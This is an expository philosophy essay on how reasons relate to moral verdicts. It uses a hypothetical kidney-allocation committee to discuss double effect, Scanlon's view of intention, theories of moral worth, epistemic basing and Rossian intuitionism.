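# The role of justification in moral judgement

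## Verdicts, reasons and what it means for reasons to matter

A moral judgement usually consists of a verdict and the reasons someone gives for it. The verdict might be that an act was wrong, that it was permissible, or that option A is the one to choose. People reach sound verdicts for poor reasons, defend bad verdicts with respectable arguments, and sometimes hold a firm verdict without being able to name any reasons. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and, more recently, computer scientists have asked how much the reasons add once the verdict is known. They disagree, largely because they ask for different purposes.

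Lord Mansfield, who presided over England's court of King's Bench for 32 years in the eighteenth century, gave a well-known piece of advice in favour of verdicts without reasons. As John Stuart Mill retells it in *A System of Logic* (1843), a man of practical good sense, with no legal education or experience as a judge, had become governor of a colony and would have to preside in its court. Mansfield told him to give his decisions boldly, because they would probably be right, but never to give reasons, because they would almost certainly be wrong. In another version, from John Cordy Jeaffreson's *A Book About Lawyers* (1867) and reproduced on the quotation site WIST (2021), Mansfield is less confident about the decisions, saying that they "may be right" while the reasons "are sure to be wrong".

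Mill explained why the advice could be sound. The governor would judge from his experience of many particular cases, without relying on any general principle. Any reason he gave from the bench would be an afterthought, so a bad reason would be no evidence of a bad decision. Mill compared him to an English dyer, famous for fine colours, whom a Scottish manufacturer hired to teach his other workmen. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful. The manufacturer wanted him to convert the handfuls into weights, but he could not, so he was unable to teach his skill to anyone.

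Mill still thought that reasons matter. He thought Mansfield would have much preferred a judge of equal experience who could also explain and justify his judgments, and Mill himself regarded the lack of general principles as a defect and a frequent source of error. At most, the advice shows that a certain kind of judge can decide the case at hand correctly without a good explanation. It has no bearing on what the losing party should be told or how the governor's successor is to learn the job.

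### Kinds of reason

Part of the difficulty is that "reason" has several meanings. A *stated reason* is a consideration that someone offers in support of a verdict, whether or not it led them to that verdict. A *normative reason* is a consideration that really counts in favour of an act or a verdict. A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which someone actually based their act or verdict.

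A single consideration can be a normative reason for an action, the agent's motivating reason and the reason she states. Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reasons for Action* (2016), uses the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. If the tax will reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may also be what motivates the minister. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her motivating reason is then the benefit to the company, which does not count in favour of the tax. If she tells parliament that she introduced it to reduce child obesity, she gives a good normative reason for the tax but misstates her own motive.

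Normative reasons can also conflict. One reason to tell a joke might be that it is funny, and a reason not to tell it might be that it will embarrass someone. Philosophers call each of these a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it counts to some extent but other reasons may outweigh it. A person can therefore cite a genuine reason for a verdict and still reach the wrong verdict.

Justifying a verdict differs from explaining it. Justifying it means showing that normative reasons support it. Explaining it means identifying what produced it, which may include things the judge never considered, such as tiredness or the order in which the files arrived. Alvarez and Way illustrate the difference with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but the fact that he believed in it is what explains the killing.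 Nothing justifies the killing, and explaining it completely would not help to justify it.

An *intuition* is a moral verdict that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. A *post hoc justification* consists of reasons that someone finds after reaching a verdict and that played no part in reaching it. A post hoc justification may be correct, though the phrase is often used as an accusation. Someone can reach a verdict by intuition and later find considerations that really do favour it, but she cannot truthfully claim that they led her to it.

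### One kidney, two patients

A hypothetical hospital committee has one kidney and two patients who could receive it. Patient A has spent seven years on the waiting list, is getting worse on dialysis, and would probably gain fifteen years of life from a transplant. Patient B has waited one year, is stable, and would probably gain five years. A has no dependants and B has three. A's family has given money to the hospital, and B owns a well-known local business.

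The set-up follows an existing research design. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the US public, who imagined themselves as community members of a hospital committee and chose between two patients at a time. Other researchers have put such choices to language models, in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026).

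Real allocation in the United States is more mechanical. According to the US National Academies, a first step removes patients who are incompatible with the organ, and a "match run" then ranks the rest, with waiting time as the main factor for kidneys. *How we match organs*, from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), also lists immune compatibility, distance from the donor hospital, survival benefit, and whether the patient is a child or has been a living donor. Human discretion enters earlier, when a transplant programme uses its own criteria to decide whether a patient joins the waiting list. *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy*, a white paper from the ethics committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), objects that the non-medical criteria commonly lack clear standards and that programmes apply them inconsistently. The imaginary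 committee is therefore a simplification, but transplant programmes do make the kind of judgement it makes.

The American Medical Association (AMA) offers one standard for which reasons are good ones here. In *Allocating limited health care resources*, it tells physicians to rely on medical need, including urgency, and on the likelihood and duration of benefit and the change in quality of life. It rules out social worth and other non-medical characteristics. By these criteria the kidney should go to A. Not everyone would accept the criteria as they stand. Twelve of the twenty people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed counted dependants as relevant, mostly because a transplant for a parent helps more people, while others thought this unfair to patients without children. Participants also disagreed about which patient to choose. In one difficult pair, 14 of the 20 chose the same patient,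 and in another only 12 did. Assuming A is the right choice, the committee's verdict and reasons can combine in the following ways.

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | A, because A's need is more urgent and A stands to gain more years | A, because A's family gives money to the hospital | A, without explanation |
| **Wrong verdict** | B, because a mislabelled test result makes B's need look more urgent | B, because B owns a well-known business | B, without explanation |

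A wrong verdict with good reasons may look odd. Urgency is the right sort of consideration, but B's need is not in fact more urgent. Some philosophers would deny that the committee chose wrongly, because they think a fact bears on what people ought to do only if they are able to know it. Alvarez and Way discuss a case from Judith Thomson in which, by a freak coincidence, flicking a light switch at home will badly burn the neighbour. Many people find it hard to accept that someone who could not have foreseen this ought to leave the switch alone. Others separate two senses of "ought", one relative to all the facts and one relative to what the person knows. On that view the committee chose wrongly in the first sense and rightly in the second. A committee can also reach a wrong verdict with good reasons by acting on a real but weaker reason. If B's dependants do count for something, a committee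 that let them override A's much greater need would have had a good reason, though not a sufficient one.

"No reasons" is ambiguous too. A committee may have excellent reasons and keep them to itself. A member may have a strong intuition in favour of A but be unable to support it when a colleague presses her. Or the committee may toss a coin, so that nothing about either patient influences the choice. The minutes would look the same in all three cases. The coin toss can be defensible when the patients are closely matched, since the AMA recommends an objective and transparent mechanism for choosing between patients who do not differ substantially. The committee would then have a reason for tossing the coin but no reason to prefer the patient who won.

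### Five questions

When people ask whether the reasons matter, they may be asking any of five things.

1. Do the reasons bear on whether the act is right?
2. Do they bear on what credit or blame the decider deserves?
3. Do they bear on whether the decider knows or understands the answer?
4. Do they bear on what the decider owes to the people affected?
5. Do they bear on how the decider will judge the next case?

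People who agree that normative reasons matter to rightness can still disagree about whether motivating reasons do. One committee might choose A because of A's medical need, and another because of the family's donations. In both cases A receives the organ and B goes without. Someone who thinks that only normative reasons settle whether an act is right will see no difference in rightness, because A's need favours the transplant whether or not anybody on the committee noticed it. An opponent can reply that rewarding a donor and treating the sickest patient are different acts, even if the surgeon's movements are the same, so the motive is part of what the committee did.

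Credit and blame depend more obviously on motives, so an answer about rightness does not carry over to them. Philosophers use *moral worth* for the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing. A person can consistently hold that the committee swayed by donations did the right thing but deserves no credit for it. In the case of the mislabelled test result, the committee reached the wrong verdict but may deserve no blame.

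*Moral understanding* is different again. It means grasping why something is right or wrong, and not only that it is. Imagine a committee member who votes for A because an experienced colleague, whose judgement has always been reliable, told her that A should have the kidney. Her motives are conscientious, and she may even know that A is the right choice, but if she cannot see what makes it right, she seems to lack moral understanding. A member who guesses is worse placed. Alvarez and Way describe someone who bets on a horse because of a hunch that it will win, and it does. On the view they are illustrating, the fact that the horse would win did not guide the bettor, who was merely lucky. A member who voted correctly on a groundless hunch would be lucky in the same way.

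What the committee owes the people affected depends on the reasons it states, because B will see no others. The AMA wants physicians to explain the applicable policies or procedures to patients who do not get the resource, and to the public. The OPTN paper criticizes non-medical listing criteria as often not transparent to patients. If B has a claim to an explanation, a committee could reach the right verdict from the best motives, with full understanding, and still wrong B by saying nothing. People could dispute whether B has such a claim, and whether explaining a general policy would satisfy it or B must be given the reasons in this particular case.

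Agreement on a verdict can be most misleading when the next case comes up. Most of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought that time on the waiting list should count, but for different reasons. Some treated a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others as a matter of fairness to those who had waited longest. The interviewers had told everyone that life expectancy on dialysis averages five to ten years, so several participants gave weight to waiting time only within that range. Now suppose that the next two patients have waited one year and three years and are otherwise alike. A member who cares about fairness in the queue will choose the patient with the longer wait, while a member who starts counting at five years will have no reason to prefer either. Both would have picked A over B, so no one could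 predict their disagreement from that vote alone.

Stated reasons can influence decisions as well as help predict them. The legal scholar Emily Sherwin, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, observes that modern judges openly make law for future cases when they explain their decisions, sometimes by stating principles or reasons from which later outcomes follow. Likewise, if a hospital committee records "greater medical need" as its reason, later patients can hold it to that reason. Mill thought that stating a general reason also helps the decider, because it prompts comparison with other cases. His example was a Roman who expected Commodus to be a just ruler because the emperors immediately before him had been. If the Roman had stated his reason in general form, that all Roman emperors are just, he would at once have thought of Nero.

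The answers can conflict within a single decision. Suppose that one committee gives the kidney to A because A's need is greater, and declines to explain its decision. A second committee gives it to A because of the family's donations, and sends B a careful letter about urgency and expected years of life. What the letter says about the two patients is true and justifies the verdict, but it is not why the committee reached it. The first committee deserves more credit and is the safer judge of the next case, where the donor's relative may be the healthier patient. But it has given B no explanation, and B could not tell from one committee's letter and the other's silence which of them to trust.

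## Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

The committee's decision to give A the kidney because of the family's donations raises the first two of the five questions, whether the decision was right and whether the committee deserves credit for it.

Mill held in *Utilitarianism* that someone who saves a drowning man does what is right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of a reward. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly quotes Mill's general claim that the motive "has nothing to do with the morality of the action", although it matters greatly to how we should judge the agent.

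Mill was answering a clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, who had imagined a tyrant pulling his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill agreed that this rescue was not right, but he thought the tyrant differed from an ordinary rescuer in intention as well as motive. The rescue was the first step in a plan to torture the man, and that made it a different act. For Mill, the intention is what the agent wills to do, and the motive is the feeling that makes him will it, so a motive affects rightness only if it changes the act. The committee swayed by donations has no further plans for A, so Mill would presumably call its decision right and think less of its members.

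### Double effect and the trolley cases

An older tradition gives intention a larger role. The doctrine of double effect grew out of Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Aquinas thought that a person may fight off an attacker, even if the attacker dies, so long as he aims at saving his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard modern version, which Joseph Mangan published in 1949. A person may do something that she foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

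1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. She intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a sufficiently serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

"Intend" here covers a person's goal and the means she chooses to reach it, but not everything she knows will follow. Unintended harm can still be wrong. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he only means to relieve the pain, because the fourth condition is not met. Some secular versions drop the absolute ban on intended harm and hold only that causing harm as a means requires more justification than causing the same harm as a side effect.

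Philosophers often test the doctrine on a pair of cases from *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), which develops an example of Philippa Foot's. In both, a runaway trolley, or tram, is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. In the first case, a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson thought she may do this. In the second, the bystander is on a footbridge next to a very heavy man, whose body would stop the trolley if she pushed him over the railing. Everyone Thomson asked said she may not push him, although again one person would die and five would live.

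The doctrine of double effect seems to explain the difference. At the switch, the workman's death does not help save the five, since turning the trolley would have saved them even if he had not been there. On the footbridge, the bystander needs the trolley to hit the man, so the harm to him is her means of saving the others. Psychologists later used the same cases to study how people reach moral verdicts.

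Thomson's own explanation does not appeal to the bystander's intention. In both the switch and footbridge cases, the bystander turns a threat to five people into a threat to one. Diverting the trolley at the switch does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, but shoving a man off the footbridge would infringe his rights even if he landed unhurt.

Thomson added a loop to show that using someone as a means could not be the explanation. The side track curves back to the main track, so the trolley would hit the five from the other side if the one workman's body did not stop it. The bystander needs him to be hit, as she does on the footbridge, but Thomson did not believe that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference. McMahan does not share her intuition. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), he supposes that the bystander throws the switch and then finds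 she has time to free the man on the side track. She would obviously have to free him if there were no loop, and McMahan thinks she must do so even with the loop, when freeing him would doom the five. In that case, it is hard to see how she could have been entitled to send the trolley at him. Thomson went further in 2008 and gave up the view that a bystander may throw the switch, even for the original case, and neither side can rest much on these intuitions.

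It is also hard to say what counts as the means. The five on the track survive because a body blocks the trolley, and the plan would work equally well if the man lived. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, accepts that whoever pushes him therefore does not intend to kill him. She compares the case to that of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, intending to absorb the blast but not to die. On her view, the push is wrong because it is unfair to force the man to block the trolley. She may be right, but then fairness, rather than the ban on intended killing, explains why the bystander may not push him.

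Descriptions of what people intend may themselves depend on moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower seems to have killed him on purpose, while someone who does it to save five people seems only to have foreseen his death. If people decide what was intended partly by deciding what was wrong, they cannot then use the intention to explain why the act was wrong.

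### The case against intention

In another familiar pair of cases, two agents do the same thing. In McMahan's version, two pilots in a just war each bomb a military facility beside a children's hospital, destroying both buildings. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber hits the facility only because the explosion will bring down the hospital, and he wants the children's deaths to frighten the enemy into surrender. According to the doctrine of double effect, the tactical bomber may act if the military gain is great enough, but the terror bomber may not.

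Thomson thought this absurd. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs and hears that it depends on what he would be intending. Nobody, she thought, can really expect him to settle the matter by "looking inward". T. M. Scanlon built a more general argument on this point, first in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* and then in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). It runs roughly as follows:

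1. To ask whether an act is permissible is to ask whether one may choose to do it.
2. The answer depends on the reasons for and against the act, such as a promise, a military objective or the number of people who will die.
3. The agent's own intention is not normally one of those reasons.
4. Her intention shows which considerations she treated as reasons, and so whether she decided well or badly.
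5. A bad intention is therefore a ground for criticizing her, but it does not in itself make a permissible act impermissible.

Scanlon argues that when someone breaks a promise to make money, the act is wrong because of the promise, not because of his selfishness, which explains why he ignored the promise. He treats the bombers in the same way. The rules of war permit deadly force against military objectives if civilian losses are proportionate. A raid that only kills civilians has no such justification, whatever the pilot intends. If a raid on a munitions plant is justified, it remains so even if the pilot hopes that the civilian deaths will demoralize the country. Scanlon also borrows an example from Thomson, in which a dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. If the doctor on duty dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death, that is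 a serious fault in her, but it doesn't follow that he must wait in pain for a doctor with better motives.

McMahan thinks the pilot's question has misled people. A pilot who is still making up his mind has no settled intention yet, and his conclusion about what is permissible will help to form one. But a terror bomber who already has his reason can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and the answer is no.

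Thomson answers this sort of reply with another example. Alfred wants to hasten his sick wife's death, and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may give it to her, even though he would be trying to kill her. McMahan answers that Alfred may give her the medicine but may not give it to her in order to kill her. What someone may do depends on his options, not on which of them he is willing to take. McMahan admits that Alfred's mistake complicates matters, since an act can be permissible relative to the facts and impermissible relative to what the agent believes. He also thinks that if Alfred has no duty to part with the medicine, because it is rare and expensive, people who know what it is should encourage him to give it to her. They have strong reason to prevent her death and comparatively little to prevent him from acting on a bad intention.

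Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to things people can choose between, and that people cannot choose what to see as a reason. In his example, a woman saves a man she hates, only because his death would enrich his heir, her political opponent. If Scanlon is right, she did not have the option of saving the man for a better reason, so it is a mistake to say that she ought to have done so. Since she was obviously permitted to save him, she was permitted to save him for the reason she had.

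McMahan first points out that wanting to limit an opponent's campaign funds is not wrongful. Those who think that intention matters to permissibility need only rule out wrongful reasons, not demand admirable ones, so they can allow that a person who refrains from theft only to stay out of prison does nothing impermissible. He then objects to Scanlon's premise. Suppose that someone could save a stranger at trivial cost, but has nothing to gain by it and is unable to see the stranger's need as a reason. She has no other reason to act on, so by Scanlon's standard she cannot choose to save the stranger, and letting the stranger die cannot be impermissible, which is very hard to believe. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, finds a related problem. People also choose the means to their goals by judging what they have reason to do. If such judgements are not matters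 of choice, no act that someone performs as a means to an end could be impermissible. These are good objections to the argument about choice, but the five-step argument does not depend on it.

Scanlon's critics also ask why a victim should care about the intention if the harm is the same. Frances Kamm, whom McMahan quotes, argues that the people under the bombs have no right to have the pilot act for a good reason. McMahan replies with a case about killing and letting die. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man, and a passer-by could prevent it only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of his own bones. He may therefore let the man die, but it does not follow that he may shoot the man first to keep his organs in good condition for transplants, even though the man would have died at the same time anyway. Many opponents of double effect agree that killing is worse than letting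 die, so they already accept that the agent's part in a death can matter when it makes no difference to how the victim fares. This makes Kamm's reason for dismissing intention less persuasive, though it does not prove that intention matters.

Scanlon's rules of war allow armies to kill civilians in the course of destroying a factory, but not to kill the same number to break the country's morale. Moschella thinks that Scanlon merely assumes this difference, which needs an explanation. She explains it with natural law theory, which holds that intentional damage to a basic human good, such as life, is always wrong. On this view, choosing a death, even as a regrettable means, sets the agent's will against that good in a way that accepting one as a side effect need not. She grants that the doctrine depends on a theory of this general kind. That limits the appeal of her defence, since many people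 think that intentional killing can be justified, for instance in self-defence.

Moschella also offers a case meant to vary only the intention. The person on the side track is a politician whose policies the bystander thinks harmful. In one version the bystander throws the switch only to save the five. In the other she also wants the politician dead. Moschella thinks the act is right in the first version and wrong in the second. She asks us to imagine the bystander honestly telling the politician's widower what she did, since he would surely care about the difference. Scanlon can agree that he is right to care, because the bystander's reasons show her attitude to his wife, and still deny that the bystander should have left the five to die. Moschella can reply, as McMahan does about Alfred, that the bystander should have thrown the switch, but only to save the five. The two sides would then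 agree about what should happen to the trolley but disagree about whether permissibility applies to throwing the switch or to throwing it for a particular reason.

### When the reason makes the act what it is

Some acts cannot be described without the reason for them. An employer who dismisses a woman because the firm has lost its main client does not discriminate against her, but one who dismisses her because she is a woman does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its discussion of discrimination that the second dismissal seems discriminatory even if all the employees are women, so that no man is treated better. Mill's distinction can accommodate such cases, since he held only that a motive does not affect the morality of an act when it makes no difference to the act itself.

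Scanlon allows that intentions can affect permissibility indirectly. As Lillehammer summarizes his view, a bad intention may make further harm more likely, and it may also mean that the agent is misleading someone. A person who fusses over a rich relative's health to get into the will is deceiving the relative about why he is there. Similarly, an apology presents the speaker as sorry, so someone who apologizes only to keep her job leads the other person to forgive her on a false basis. On Scanlon's account, this is wrong because it is deceptive, and her real reason matters because the apology misrepresents it.

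Discrimination is harder to explain in this way, since a bigot may be open about his reasons. Scanlon argues that it is wrong because it insults people by treating them as inferior and because, when many others share the attitude, its victims lose access to important goods and opportunities. Lillehammer objects that a single act can be wrong without this background. He imagines someone telling a true and embarrassing story about a man in front of him and his friends, purely to humiliate him. The victim may be so used to such treatment that he no longer minds, so the act need not leave him worse off. Lillehammer sees no need for a deeper principle about harm or control, since anyone who understands that this was an act of humiliation already knows what was wrong with it.

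Thomsen objects to the view that disrespect is what makes discrimination wrong, because it appears to condemn some people who do not discriminate but treat others correctly from a disrespectful motive. Lillehammer's example supports the narrower claim that a reason can make an act wrong when it determines what kind of act it is, but that a bad motive does not make every otherwise right act wrong.

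### Who deserves credit

Almost everyone agrees that motives affect credit. Kant's example in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because an honest reputation is good for business. Kant accepted that the shopkeeper does the right thing but denied that the action has moral worth. Utilitarians can draw the same distinction. Arpaly gives the example of two people who donate equal amounts to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely on her accountant's advice. The compassionate donor deserves more praise, even though both donations do equal good.

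It is less obvious what the shopkeeper lacks. One suggestion is that profit is an unreliable guide to honesty. Arpaly asks us to imagine a world in which an invisible hand ensures that the profitable thing is always the right thing. The shopkeeper would then never cheat anyone, yet it would still seem an accident that he acts well. She compares him with someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a very good novel, drawn to it by something that has nothing to do with what makes it good.

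Kant thought that an act has moral worth when the agent does it from duty, which philosophers often take to mean that she does it because it is right. Arpaly argues that this motive is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral worth. To show that it is not sufficient, she describes Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara, but he doesn't, because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron acts rightly, but he deserves no praise, since Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong.

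To show that it is not necessary, she turns to Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, fails to find one, and decides to turn him in. When the chance comes, he cannot go through with it. He concludes that he is weak and may as well give up trying to be good.

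The philosopher Jonathan Bennett took Huck to be soft-hearted, with feelings that happened to favor the right act. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no credit if he had merely felt the tenderness people feel for animals with big eyes. But on her reading, Huck comes to see Jim as a person like himself during their time on the raft, though he never puts it to himself in those terms. At one point, to his own surprise, he apologizes to Jim, which was unthinkable for a white boy in that society. If Huck is unable to betray Jim because Jim is a person, then he is responding to what makes betrayal wrong, and he deserves praise for an act he himself believes to be wrong. Arpaly accepts that this depends on how one reads his motives.

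Julia Markovits turned the idea into a general thesis. In the passage Fearnley quotes, she says that an action is morally worthy if and only if the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. The shopkeeper and Ron both fail this test, the shopkeeper because his profits are not what makes fair prices right. Huck passes it, on Arpaly's reading. A committee member who votes for A because A is sicker also passes, even if she never thinks of her vote as a moral matter.

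Her vote could still be right by luck. Suppose A's suffering moves her so much that she would have falsified B's test results if that had been necessary to get A the kidney. In fact, A has the stronger claim and she only has to vote. She votes for A because of A's need, which is also what justifies giving A the kidney, so she seems to satisfy Markovits's condition. But her getting it right is somewhat accidental, because the same feeling would have led her to commit fraud if necessary.

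On rival accounts, moral worth requires a closer connection with rightness. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, Paulina Sliwa argues that morally worthy actions come from a concern to do what is right together with knowledge that the action is right. The compassionate member does not qualify if she lacks this concern. Ron does not seem to qualify either, because he derives his true belief that he should not kill Tamara from a false principle, which is not normally a way to gain knowledge. So although Arpaly's example counts against a simple appeal to duty, it does not refute Sliwa's account.

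Zoë Johnson King requires that the agent deliberately do the right thing. A person can do something deliberately without deliberately doing everything that it amounts to. A guest may deliberately bring a red wine that turns out to be the host's favourite without deliberately bringing the host's favourite wine. Similarly, someone can deliberately help a friend, and be right to do so, without deliberately doing what is right.

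*Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023) describes the debate as one between people who think moral worth requires motivation by rightness and people who think it requires motivation by the features that make an act right. The two camps disagree most visibly about Huck. He does not know that helping Jim is right, and he is not trying to do what is right, so on Sliwa's and Johnson King's accounts his act has no moral worth. They can still admire his sympathy and think him a better person than his neighbours. But they have to explain why that admiration should not extend to his act, and anyone persuaded by Arpaly's reading will see this as a serious drawback.

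The demand for knowledge also faces a problem, which Gettier cases bring out. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, imagines two people who text a moral question to a rabbi. One gets the rabbi's reply, and the other happens to get the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone. Both justifiably believe the answer and act rightly, but only the first knows that the action is right. Sinhababu thinks they deserve the same credit. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, replies that such cases do not convincingly show that knowledge is unnecessary. A defender of Sliwa could say, for instance, that the two are equally conscientious and deserve equal credit for trying to do right, not for succeeding.

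Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, suggests that the whole dispute involves two conflicting intuitions. People think that a praiseworthy act is never right by accident, and that its worth does not depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. But if an act is not right by accident, it seems that the agent would still have acted rightly in somewhat different circumstances. Isserow argues that this is as much a problem for Kantians as for their rivals, and that both need to reconsider which kind of accident matters.

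Others have tried to repair the existing accounts. Fearnley proposes a counterfactual version of the right-reasons view, which explicitly considers what the agent would have done. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, defends the view by arguing that acts done for the right reasons no longer look accidental once we take conditional reasons into account. Cunningham, in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, thinks that neither camp succeeds, because one gives credit to people who make serious moral mistakes and the other is too conservative about who can earn it. He instead requires that the agent know how to respond to the reasons that make the act right.

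The case of the compassionate committee member suggests that part of the difficulty comes from confusing two of the five questions. Her readiness to commit fraud is an excellent reason not to let her judge the next case, but a weaker reason to deny her credit for this one, in which she saw that A was sicker and voted accordingly.

### A prejudiced committee

Suppose now that the committee chooses A because its members dislike B's ethnic group. A's need is greater, so the kidney still goes to the right patient.

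For Thomson and Scanlon, giving A the kidney is permissible, and the prejudice is a fault in how the committee decided. McMahan can say that the members acted impermissibly, because they could have chosen A based on need but instead rejected B for a wrongful reason. Neither view implies that B should have received the kidney. If McMahan is right about Alfred, an outsider who knew all the facts should let the transplant go ahead.

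Whether the committee wronged B remains in dispute. A fair committee would have reached the same verdict, so B did not lose a kidney through prejudice. But the members turned B down because of B's ethnicity, and that is discrimination whatever the medical files contained. The reason seems to be part of what they did, as it is in Lillehammer's case of humiliation. Thomsen's worry about condemning people who do not discriminate has less force here, because this committee did disadvantage B on grounds of ethnicity. Most plausibly, the committee was right to give A the kidney but wrong to reject B in the way it did.

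Its members earn no credit on any of the main accounts. If they think it their duty to favour their own group, they are in Ron's position. B's ethnicity has no bearing on who should get the kidney, so Arpaly and Markovits would give them no credit, and Sliwa could say that they do not know their choice to be right. They did set out to do the right thing, and they did it, so to deny them credit Johnson King would have to say that they did not do it deliberately, since their idea of what is right had no connection with what made the choice right.

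The committee members may deserve blame as well. According to Lillehammer, Scanlon thinks that blame depends on the attitudes that a person's reasons reveal, and that people can be blamed even for permissible acts. He can therefore hold that the committee was permitted to give A the kidney and that B has good grounds for blaming its members. But a member who voted for A because A was sicker deserves credit rather than blame for her vote, even though her prejudiced colleagues voted the same way.

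## Right verdicts held without reasons

A member of the hospital committee might feel sure that A should have the kidney, and be right, but be unable to say why. Another might be unable to explain her vote because she took the word of someone she trusts. These cases mainly concern the third of the five questions, whether the members know or understand the answer, but they also bear on whether the members deserve credit and how well they would judge the next case.

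### Having grounds and using them

Epistemologists distinguish between having justification for a belief and holding the belief justifiably. Silva and Oliveira explain in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* that a person can have justification for something she does not yet believe. A member who has read both files has good grounds for thinking that A's need is greater, even if she has not put the facts together. If A's honest face then convinces her that A's need is greater, her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she does not believe it on those grounds.

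Philosophers call the link between a belief and the grounds on which someone holds it the *basing relation*, and they disagree about what it is. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes several accounts. On the causal account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* adds that the reason must cause it in an appropriate way. News of A's decline might upset a member so much that she stops reading and settles on the first name on the list, which happens to be A's. The decline caused her belief but is not her basis for it. On a second account, basing depends on whether the reason seems to her a good one. On a third, it depends on whether she would be disposed to revise or drop the belief if she lost the reason, and on a fourth, it depends on what she would say in defence of the belief.

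Suppose that A's test results led the silent member to her verdict, although she cannot say so. On the causal account, her verdict has a good basis. It also has one on the dispositional account, provided that she would change her mind on learning that the results belonged to somebody else. On the fourth account, it has no basis until she thinks of a justification, which then becomes its basis. That is hard to accept, because the justification may have done nothing to produce the verdict. If either the causal or the dispositional account is right, her silence is weak evidence that she judged badly. Mill's colonial governor could have based his decisions on features of the cases that he had learned to recognize but not to name. A colleague who wanted to check the silent member's verdict might learn more by changing a detail in the file than by asking her to explain it.

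### Where the reasons run out

More articulate members also run out of reasons eventually. One says that A should have the kidney because A's need is more urgent. When a colleague asks why urgency matters, she replies that people in greater danger have more to lose, and he then asks why that matters.

If every justified claim needs another justified claim to support it, the chain of reasons must either go on for ever or return to a claim already used. Nobody can complete an endless chain, and a circular one does not seem to support anything. If the chain instead stops at an unjustified claim, that claim cannot justify the others. Philosophers call this the regress problem. Intuitionists conclude from it that if any moral beliefs are justified, some must be justified without resting on further beliefs.

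Intuitionists argue that the chain of reasons cannot end in ordinary facts alone, such as A's blood tests, because no collection of non-moral facts yields a moral conclusion by itself. The tests may show that A will die sooner, but the committee still needs the premise that this counts in A's favour.

The argument concerns only what must be true if any moral beliefs are justified, so a sceptic can reply that none are. Coherentists deny that reasons form a chain and think beliefs can support one another as parts of a system. The argument also does not settle where the reasons stop, so it does not by itself show that the member may stop at "A should have the kidney".

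W. D. Ross, the most influential intuitionist in current debates, thought that only general principles are self-evident, as mathematical axioms are. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed seven basic duties, which are to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, show gratitude, act justly, do good to others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Each is pro tanto, so another may outweigh it. But Bedke points out in *Intuitionism in Ethics* that Ross did not think it self-evident what to do when duties conflict, or that anyone could work it out from the duties and their weights. A person has to use judgement. H. A. Prichard, writing in 1912, had gone further and compared recognising a particular obligation to seeing that a three-sided figure must have three angles. By Ross's standards, a member who cannot explain why urgent need counts for something is not at fault. But her verdict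 that A should have the kidney weighs several considerations against one another, so Ross would have treated it as fallible opinion.

Robert Audi has given the standard modern definition of self-evidence. A self-evident proposition is a truth that meets two conditions:

1. Anyone who understands it adequately has justification for believing it.
2. Anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it.

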